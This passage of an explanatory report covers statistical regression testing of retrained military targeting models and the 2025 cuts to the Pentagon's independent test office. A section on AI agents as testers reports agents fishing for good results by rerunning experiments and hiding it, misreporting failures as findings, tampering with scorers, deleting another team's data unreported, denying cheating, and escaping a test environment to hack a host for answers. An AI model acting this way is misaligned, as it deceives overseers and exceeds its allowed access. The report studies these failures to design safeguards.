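The 14 are negative flips and the 2 in the lower left are positive flips. The other 384 images do not help to show which version is better. If retraining had made the model neither better nor worse on ambulances, each of the 16 changed answers would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more bad changes out of 16 is then:

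(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.002

The numbers 120, 16 and 1 count the ways to get exactly 14, 15 and 16 bad changes. The result is a one-sided p-value because the tester asks only whether the new version is worse. It is small enough to make chance a poor explanation for the rise from 4 errors to 16. The split between bad and good changes hardly matters, since the old version made only four errors that retraining could correct. The possible splits run from 12 bad changes and no good ones to 16 bad and 4 good, and the p-value stays below 0.006 for all of them.

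Researchers divide by different totals when they report negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all test examples, which here gives 14 out of 400, or 3.50 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* divides by the examples that the old version got right, which gives 14 out of 396, or 3.54 percent. The difference is trivial for ambulances but would be large for a type of vehicle that the old version usually missed. Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. For example, the method in *Positive-Congruent Training* trains the new model to agree with the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right.

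The paired test is less likely to detect a worse model when the test set has few images. If the set held only 40 ambulances, and the new version got four wrong that the old version had right without correcting any, the p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06. A gate that blocked a version only when the p-value was below 0.05 would release this one, even though it did worse on a tenth of the ambulances.

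Testers can avoid this by putting the burden of proof on the new version. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on language models that train on tasks they set themselves, describes a gate that requires a candidate to show a significant improvement in a paired test and counts any unmeasured check as a failure. Requiring an improvement on ambulances would be too strict for a version retrained to recognise caged tanks, but testers could require proof that its ambulance error rate is below some limit. Even the old version would have trouble meeting this requirement, because with 4 errors in 400 images, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 2.3 percent.

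A tester who checks 20 protected categories at the 5 percent level has up to a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless version, if the categories are independent. Dividing the 5 percent by 20 corrects for this and gives a threshold of 0.25 percent, which the ambulance result still meets. The calculation also requires each image to be a separate piece of evidence. If the 14 negative flips were 14 frames from one video of one ambulance, they would count as a single observation. *The Frontier Must Grow* handles this by counting a family of related items once.

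### Errors too rare to appear in the test

Suppose that after further retraining the model gets all 400 ambulances right. That does not show an error rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent images is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the highest rate at which this chance is still 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

For 400 images, r is about 0.75 percent. A model that misidentifies 1 ambulance in 134 could therefore still get a perfect score. If it classified 10,000 ambulances during a campaign, it would label about 75 of them as military vehicles.

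To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 ambulance images with no errors. If there is one error, they need about 47,000. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 345 million images for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong conclusion, because it does not take into account that errors are rare.

A rule of no errors in 30,000 images would also reject many good models. A version that misidentified only 1 ambulance in 100,000 would have a 26 percent chance of failing. If developers learned the results of 32 such tests on the same images, the correction for reuse would raise the requirement to about 250,000 images.

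No force is likely to collect 250,000 independent images of ambulances in different countries, weather and light, and from the angles at which its drones fly. Automated tests that count failures on real images therefore will not give a strong guarantee about the rarest and worst errors. For these errors, a force has to accept a weaker claim, rely partly on simulation, or limit the damage in some other way, for example by forbidding attacks near hospitals regardless of the model's output.

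### The assumptions and choices that remain

The formulas guarantee that the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy on images of the same kind, labeled in the same way. Wrong labels can ruin a test for rare errors. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors on 30,000 images.

The images must also resemble those that the model will meet in use. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure for collecting ImageNet as closely as they could, but accuracy on their 10,000 new images was still 11 to 14 points lower, mainly because the new images were slightly harder. Sampling error was at most about one point. An enemy that deliberately changes its vehicles could cause a much larger gap, which ease.ml/ci cannot detect.

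Methods that monitor a model continuously have a similar problem. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) used real streams of forecasts to test alarms that have statistical guarantees. One family of detectors went off in all 135 runs at every threshold, because the data did not satisfy the assumptions behind the guarantee. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee, which would be a sensible requirement for a military gate too.

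Adding new cases can keep a test set relevant, but scores from different months are then no longer comparable. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for a language-model application grew from 59 test scenarios to 133 over 38 runs. The application's success rate fell significantly, which the paper attributes to harder tests rather than a worse application. A regression test on a growing set must therefore rerun the old version each time.

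Even if all the assumptions hold, people have to set up the gate by choosing the categories, the tolerance, the chance of error and the number of times they will reuse the images. They also decide whether an unknown result means release or rejection, and whether two frames from one video count as one example or two. The software then applies these choices exactly, even if they are bad. *The Frontier Must Grow*, for instance, allows accuracy on each earlier test set to fall by up to 5 points. A targeting gate with the same allowance for ambulances would accept a rise in errors from 1 to 4 in 100.

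A gate can also send doubtful cases to a person. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for software that answers questions from documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version is worse by a margin that matters, 3 points by default. It blocks the version if that probability is at least 80 percent, requests human review if it is at least 50 percent, and otherwise releases the version. The ambulance regression is exactly 3 points. If the gate used only the data from the 400 ambulances, it would estimate a probability close to 50 percent, and a tiny difference in the data would determine whether anyone reviewed the new version before release.

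## Testing without people to supply the right answers

The guarantees of an automated gate hold only if testers have a set of correctly labelled images that resemble the images the model will process in use. When the enemy changes its equipment, the existing labelled images no longer represent the battlefield, which is why the force retrains its model. The new images have no labels until someone establishes what they show.

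Getting the right answers can take a while. An analyst looking at a blurred shape under netting may not know whether it is a tank, a decoy or a combine harvester until a later flight gets a better view. Drone crews who watch their own strikes can supply some answers, though mostly about things they chose to attack. Unlabelled images, however, arrive with every flight. Testers can try to use them by estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence, by having a stronger model label them and correcting its mistakes, or by using the stronger model as a judge.

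### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Image models usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn these scores into an estimate of accuracy. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, has four steps, shown here with the retrained model from the ambulance example and some invented scores:

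1. Run the model on labelled images from the old conditions. It makes 450 errors on 10,000 images.
2. Sort those images by confidence and find the score that exactly 450 of them fall below. Say it is 0.71.
3. Run the model on 5,000 unlabelled images from the front and count the scores below 0.71. Say there are 600.
4. Report that share as the error rate. The estimate is 12 percent, so accuracy has fallen from 95.5 to 88 percent.

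The method only needs the number of images below the threshold to keep matching the number the model gets wrong when conditions change, so the 450 images below the threshold need not be the same 450 that the model got wrong. Garg and colleagues can't guarantee that the counts will keep matching, but they found that one threshold worked well across many kinds of change, including corrupted images, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar varieties of a known class. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but a tester can't work out from that ratio how many percentage points an estimate for a targeting model might be off.

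Other methods rely on agreement between models. Engineers train the same network twice from different random starting points, run both copies on the unlabelled images, and use the rate of disagreement to estimate the error rate. This requires the models to be calibrated on the new images, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. Garg and colleagues point out that models calibrated on old conditions are generally no longer calibrated on new ones. Two copies trained on the same images also tend to make the same mistakes, and the method misses an error if both copies make it, such as labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle.

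### Why the images alone are not enough

Suppose the model labels 1,000 new images of vans "other". If every van is carrying bread, the model is 100 percent accurate. If the enemy has started moving ammunition in 300 of them, it is 70 percent accurate. The images and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only those must give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one.

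Garg and colleagues prove in general that even a tester who knew everything about the old labelled data and the new images could not work out an arbitrary model's accuracy without assuming something about how the two differ. The assumptions must be strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each image. If two sets of probabilities remain possible, some model will have a different accuracy under each, and the tester cannot tell which is right.

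Assumptions that sound equally harmless can lead to different results. In this invented test set, a crude model calls everything with a boxy outline a military vehicle:

| Old test set | Boxy outline | Other outline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Military vehicles | 450 | 50 |
| Other objects | 200 | 300 |

The model is right on 750 of the 1,000 images, or 75 percent. In the new, unlabelled images, the share of boxy outlines has risen from 65 to 80 percent. More military vehicles may have arrived, with each kind of object looking as it did before, which statisticians call label shift. Military vehicles would then make up 80 percent of the images, and the model's accuracy would have risen to 84 percent. Alternatively, the drone may have moved to a town with more boxy objects of every sort, where a boxy object is still military 69 percent of the time. This is called covariate shift, and accuracy would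 then be 72.5 percent. The unlabelled images fit both explanations perfectly. Garg and colleagues make the same point using overlapping bell curves instead of boxy outlines.

An enemy who adapts can break both assumptions, for example by fitting cages to tanks, which changes how they look, or by carrying ammunition in vans, which changes how the vans should be classified but not how they look. A confidence estimate might well fall when caged tanks appear, because they look different from the tanks in the training data. It would probably not fall when the vans appear, because they look exactly like the vans in the training data. It would also not reveal the ambulance regression, since it gives only one figure for all the images. A falling estimate is a good reason to send images to human labellers, but a steady estimate is weak support for releasing a new version.

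### Correcting a machine's labels with a small human sample

A force can have a larger model label the new images and then ask people to label a random few hundred of them. The human labels show how far the machine's labels are wrong on average, and the tester subtracts that error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked this out as a general method. For accuracy, the estimate is:

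(1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s is 1 if the tested model's answer matches the true label and 0 if it doesn't, and s̃ is the same score computed with the machine's label. The first sum runs over N images that only the machine has labelled. The second runs over n images that people have also labelled, and measures the machine's bias.

Suppose the machine labels 10,000 new images, and the tested model is 92.0 percent accurate by those labels. People and the machine both label another 500 images, drawn at random from the same flights.

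| 500 images with both labels | Right by the machine's label | Wrong by the machine's label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right by the human label | 425 | 10 |
| Wrong by the human label | 30 | 35 |

The model is right on 435 images (87.0 percent) according to the human labels and 455 (91.0 percent) according to the machine's labels. The machine's labels therefore overstate the model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 92.0 − 4.0 = 88.0 percent.

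| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95 percent margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 92.0% | ± 0.5 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 87.0% | ± 2.9 points |
| Both, with the correction | 88.0% | ± 2.5 points |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin of error but is almost certainly wrong. Another million machine labels would shrink the margin further without making the figure more accurate.

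*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies every machine score by a weight, λ. The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight, adding the machine labels never makes the estimate less precise. The best weight in this example is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 87.7 percent with a margin of 2.4 points. Testers would need about 770 human labels to get the same precision without machine labels, so the 10,000 machine labels save them from labelling about 270 images.

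Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantee requires no assumptions about the labelling model. They demonstrated the method on data from several fields, including remote sensing. But the sample that people label has to represent the other images, and in a war it easily might not. If analysts skip the blurred shapes they can't identify, the correction will reflect how well the labelling model does on easy images, and the tester will apply it to the hard ones.

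An average correction can also miss a fault in a small category, especially if the labelling model and the tested model share it. They may well share a fault if engineers trained both on the same archive or started both from the same public model. Of the 400 ambulances in the running example, the retrained model mistakes 16 for military vehicles. If the labelling model makes the same mistake on 12 of those, its labels will show 388 ambulances and 4 errors. That is about 1 in 100, the same as the old version's rate, so the regression won't show up in the results. Even if people then label a random tenth of all the images, there is a 28 percent chance that they label none of those 12.

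*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a paper on language models, warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge's quality is uneven across the test set. It proposes including the judge's false positive and false negative rates in the estimate, separately for different kinds of output. For targeting, that would mean measuring the labelling model's errors on ambulances separately, which would require finding many real ambulances and labelling them by hand. A labelling model that uses a different sensor, such as infrared when the drone's model uses an ordinary camera, might share fewer mistakes with it. That would also need checking, because an ambulance's warm engine looks much like an army truck's in infrared.

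### What an AI judge can save

Without human labels, the stronger model acts as the judge, and its verdicts are treated as correct. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how poorly this can work when the judge isn't stronger than the model it evaluates.

Suppose the old version of the munition's model, which is 94 percent accurate, judges two retrained candidates. Both get right everything the old version does, and more. Candidate A is 95 percent accurate and candidate B is 97 percent accurate. A disagrees with the judge on 1 percent of the images and B on 3 percent, so the judge scores A at 99 percent and B at 97. This reverses their true order, because every caged tank that B has learned to recognise counts as an error.

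A judge that agrees with experts on 90 percent of verdicts can still overrate or underrate a model by up to 10 points. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 20 points. To confirm the 1.5-point gain of the retrained version in the ambulance example, a judge would have to be right more than 99.25 percent of the time. Dorner and colleagues also tested a model as judge on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they used answers from Llama 3 70B, a language model that got 79 percent of the questions right, as the key, the ten best models were ranked badly out of order.

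Their main theorem covers the case where people correct the judge's bias with a random sample of true labels. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges, no method that is right on average can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A test that needs 10,000 human labels without a judge will still need at least 5,000 with one, however many machine labels the force collects. No formula can do better in this setting than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

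A small example shows where the limit comes from. The tested model and the judge each make 50 errors on 1,000 images. The judge would be most useful if it never erred on the same image as the model. The two would then disagree on 100 images, and the judge would be wrong on 50 of them. Even in this best case, half of the judge's alarms would be false, and people would have to label some images to learn that share. The judge would reduce the labeling people must do by 47 percent, and by less if it shared mistakes with the model.

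A better judge can save more. If it makes ε times as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε.

| Judge's errors for every 100 by the model | Greatest possible saving | Human labels still needed, of 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 times | 5,000 |
| 50 | 4 times | 2,500 |
| 25 | 8 times | 1,250 |
| 10 | 20 times | 500 |

Real savings tend to fall well short of these limits. In the prediction-powered example, the labelling model made 40 errors and the tested model 65, which would allow a saving of up to 3.25 times, but the actual saving was about 1.5 times. On MMLU, the saving exceeded a factor of two in only two situations. In one, leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the other, where the saving was only slightly above two, a judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts on a model about 5 percent less accurate than itself. On a test of chatbot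 answers, the possible saving came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Those language models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved. A force would still have to measure how far its own aerial-image recognisers share their errors.

Targeting has one advantage here. The model aboard a drone has to run on a small computer and answer at once, whereas a judge model on the ground can be a hundred times larger, spend a minute on each image and look at the whole video instead of one frame. Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and this may be such a case. But the judge has to be better on the new images, and its size may not help much if its training also predates the cages. The only way to find out is to compare its answers with true labels.

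The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample of the images. They can do better by labelling every image on which the judge and the model disagree, as long as they also label a random sample of the images on which the two agree, because any shared mistakes would be among those.

Human labels can also be wrong. Dorner and colleagues apply the same limit to poorly instructed crowdworkers. If a tired labeller identifies vehicles under netting less accurately than the model does, that labeller's answers are little more useful than a weak judge's. For the hardest images, the reliable evidence may be soldiers' inspection of a wreck or a close-range photograph of the vehicle from a later flight, and people usually have to collect that evidence.

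### Could AI agents design and run the tests?

AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can already write and run the code for a regression test. Whether they can decide what to test and report the result honestly is still an open question.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on AI agents given staff work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A test designer with those habits would probably repeat last year's list of vehicles.

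*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a worrying mistake in an earlier round, which covered 11 tasks according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who looked at a few of the failed runs would probably have noticed the mistake. An agent testing a munition's targeting model would make a similar mistake if it fed the model images at the wrong resolution and concluded that the model could not see tanks.

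The two leading models in that round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of Epoch's criteria on average. Agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. Running a fixed comparison of two versions is much closer to clearly defined work than deciding which categories the comparison should include.

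Agents also distort results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better training method. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, although their recorded reasoning showed they recognised that this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. The researchers had to check every result by hand. Statistical corrections are meant to prevent this abuse of repeated testing, but the gate has to count the attempts itself, because a correction for 32 attempts is too weak if the agent made 200 and reported 32.

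Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

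The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies each rate to a hypothetical agent that tests one retrained model a week.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cheated tests in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 |
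| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 9.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 32.7 |

These cheating rates may not carry over to weapon testing, where the tasks and incentives to cheat are different. But they do show that a test run by an AI agent is hard to judge without knowing which agent ran it. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it was among the six models that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

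Agents' work has to be checked independently because an agent that cheated may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security evaluation. If agents retrain the munition's model, the independent test images have to be stored where those agents cannot reach them, because the agents might break a rule against looking at them.

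Having one agent check another helps less than one might expect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A force that used agents both to retrain and to test its models should therefore keep the two groups' records apart and not let the training agents read about tricks that the testing agents have caught.

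Engineers could also test the agent itself by preparing a version of the model with a known fault, for instance by labelling some ambulances as army trucks before training, and submitting it like any other. The agent would fail the test if it approved this version, whatever reasons it gave in its report. People would have to choose the faults and keep them secret, but they would need only a handful of such versions a year. The method works best for faults that someone can imagine, so the people choosing them should include some who have recently seen what the enemy is driving.

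## The Pentagon's independent test office and the cuts of 2025

American law already provides for testers who are independent of both the developer and the service that wants the weapon. They work in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, and the directive on autonomous weapons lets the director decide how much testing a changed weapon needs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians.

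### Why Congress wanted separate testers

Congress created the office in 1983, after several weapons failed in combat or in tests. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* adds the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which had no full test program until late in development and couldn't meet its requirements for weight, water operations or troop capacity.

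The armed services still run most operational tests themselves. But a service that has spent years asking Congress to fund a weapon has a reason to interpret an unclear result favourably, so the law requires someone outside the service to check the test plan and judge the result.

PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the amended statute, sets out the director's position. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can report findings directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. By January 31 each year, the director must send Congress a report on the department's operational testing, including a version that can be made public.

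Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined the testing of 13 weapon systems and found that the office's oversight made realistic and thorough tests more likely. The argument of 2025 was already being made then, as the Pentagon had just proposed changing the office's practices to save time and money.

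### What the director can and cannot stop

The director's main powers, set out in *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, apply to major acquisition programs. Operational testing of such a program cannot begin until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The program cannot go beyond low-rate production until the test is complete and the secretary and Congress have the director's report. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

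The law requires a report from the office before a weapon enters full production, but even a damning report satisfies the requirement. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* therefore overstates the rule when it says that no weapon can enter full production without the office's sign-off. The department can even send a weapon into operational use before the report exists, in which case the director only has to deliver the report as soon as practicable.

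Two other provisions limit how far a program could automate this test. By law, the operational test required before full production must be a field test under realistic combat conditions, for typical military users, and an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or documents does not count. Comparing two versions of a targeting model on stored images would give useful evidence but could not meet this requirement alone. The law also bars a contractor that helped develop a system from any part in setting the criteria for its operational evaluation. If the company that trained the model also wrote the release gate, the program could not take those criteria from the gate.

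However, these provisions concern the decision to begin full production and do not require a new test each time developers retrain a model in a weapon that has already passed. The loitering munition in the earlier example is probably also too small a program to count as major, although the director can designate it as one. Most of the safeguards that apply after it is retrained come from the directive and the manual, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

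### What the testers found on the F-35

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented case of a weapon that changes constantly after delivery. It receives frequent software releases and, separately, mission data files, which help it identify the radars and other threats its sensors detect. A government laboratory compiles these files into a package called a mission data load. When an enemy changes its radars, the laboratory has to update the files, much as developers retrain a targeting model when an enemy welds cages onto its tanks.

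In its review for fiscal 2017, DOT&E estimated that the laboratory would need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified load for the aircraft's operational test. That period included making the files as well as checking them, and the laboratory was using cumbersome software and outdated or incomplete hardware. Three years later, DOT&E reported that the laboratory still lacked the equipment to test the files fully under realistic stress. The long wait is weak evidence that human testers are slow, because better tools might have shortened it considerably.

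In 2018 the program planned to speed up its software releases and deliver new capabilities every six months. DOT&E called this plan high risk because each release would contain so much. DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2022 the program was sending "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software to operational units, and that operational testers kept finding faults that needed correction. The developers' own tests had presumably missed those faults.

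The problems grew worse with new onboard computers called Technology Refresh 3. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) quotes the office's finding that the upgrade "was predominately unusable" for most of 2025. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the military had received no combat-capable aircraft with the new computers by the end of fiscal year 2025.

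The F-35's initial operational test is good evidence for people who think the system is too slow. Testers flew the first scored events in January 2018 and completed the last trials, in a simulator, five years and eight months later, in September 2023. DOT&E attributes part of the delay to repeated discoveries of faults in the simulator, which still had 65 known deficiencies when those trials began. The office also had little power to stop production. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the office delivered its classified report in February 2024 and that the under secretary for acquisition approved full-rate production in March, during a pause of nearly a year in which the government was not accepting new aircraft.

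Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, also criticized the office's fiscal 2024 findings. In a reply quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, the company called the data "dated" and pointed out that some recorded defects were as minor as a wrong serial number on paperwork. An annual report does describe software that developers may since have replaced, and if a model is retrained every week, the version in the report could be 50 versions old.

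### How far the comparison with retrained models carries

F-35 software and mission data are conventional. Programmers write the code, and specialists prepare the data in a form they can inspect. An engineer can change the entry for one radar without changing the others. A tester still has to look for unexpected interactions but knows where to start, unlike someone testing a retrained model.

The time needed to test an F-35 is also a poor guide to the time needed to test a targeting model. An F-35 test may require aircraft, pilots and a range with simulated enemy radars, while a computer can run a targeting model on 10,000 stored images in minutes. The slow part of testing a model is getting new images with correct labels, and the F-35 record contains little information about that.

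The finding that carries over best is that realistic tests reveal faults developers have missed. The record is less clear about whether the testers have to be independent. Lockheed Martin's engineers might have found many of the same faults if they had flown the same missions. But they would have had less reason to publish them, and nobody outside the program would have known that units were receiving poorly tested software.

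Developmental and operational testing have also begun to merge in practice. In fiscal 2025, most of the aircraft reserved for developmental testing already had the new computers, so operational testers flew some of the early trials of software for the older computers. DOT&E describes these trials as an extension of the development effort. Involving operational testers early finds faults sooner, but testers who help to fix a release may find it harder to judge afterwards.

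### The order of May 2025

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo that Hegseth signed on May 27, gave the office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason for the cuts. The memo did not list these functions, but it cited an internal review that found they slowed the delivery of weapons. The office could keep 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 service members. Within seven days, the remaining civilian staff were to receive dismissal notices and all contractor support was to end.

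Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Pay for about 100 civilians is only a small part of that, so most of the saving had to come from contracts. The largest supplier of expertise was the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that also stores the department's raw test data. CBS News obtained a letter in which the institute's president told staff that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office.

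The office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, may also have motivated the cuts. Anonymous sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said the plan was at least part of the reason, but the memo does not mention Golden Dome.

Reports disagree about the office's original size, partly because they count different things. GAO uses 126, the number of authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, including 82 civilians and 12 service members, while CBS News counts 118 civilians. It is unclear why the civilian figures of 82, 106 and 118 differ. The percentage cut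 depends on which figures are used. Going from 126 posts to 30 is a cut of 76 percent, while going from 94 people to 45 is a cut of 52 percent.

### What the auditors found

GAO audited the reorganisation from January to June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
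|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column totals 37 fewer posts than the 126 that GAO counts overall. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), one of these directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would probably have included AI. The cyber and space teams have recovered most of their posts, but the land team, which would probably oversee a munition that finds and attacks tanks, has 5 of its original 19.

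The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Other counts differ, partly because the list changes during the year. POGO (2026), for example, reports a fall from 251 to 152.

Some removals did not reduce scrutiny, because the programs had finished testing, merged or ended. A defense official told the news site Task & Purpose that the office dropped the fire control system of the Army's new M7 rifle after its staff had observed and reported on extensive tests. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and it is hard to know whether it would have decided the same with its old staff. The number of listed programs per authorized civilian post still rose, from about 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026, even after the partial recovery.

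Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and named electronic warfare as a gap. GAO also reported that ending the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses cut off access to centralised test data for about two months, and that the office lost some of the secure rooms needed for classified work. Losing the data would be especially damaging for a retrained model, because a tester who cannot retrieve last year's images and results has nothing to compare the new version with.

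The auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but they did not identify a case of this. Much of their evidence comes from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, though the missing data and the shorter list do not depend on anyone's opinion.

The office also oversees few of the weapons that the services develop through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. Military Times reports that by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, and that action officers feared the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. New drones with frequently retrained models seem likely candidates for this route.

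Congress has pushed back a little. A law of December 2025 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, and explicitly allows the director to hire research centres such as the institute. PolicyRisk shows that the law also tells the director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A secretary in a hurry could cite that instruction against a demanding test plan. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and had still not submitted the report by May 2026.

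### A new director and the hope of automation

Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026. She is a computer engineer who specialised in AI and had earlier advised the office on software and cybersecurity, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At her 2025 confirmation hearing, she promised to press for "automation everywhere I possibly can", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025).

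The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* contains more detailed written answers. Henninger wanted more simulation, closer links between developmental and operational testing, and automation to speed up data collection, analysis and test planning. Digital tools would take over routine tasks so that staff could concentrate on harder analysis. Her plan is to help testers, not to fill the abolished posts with software, and it assumes that the office still has people with the expertise for that analysis.

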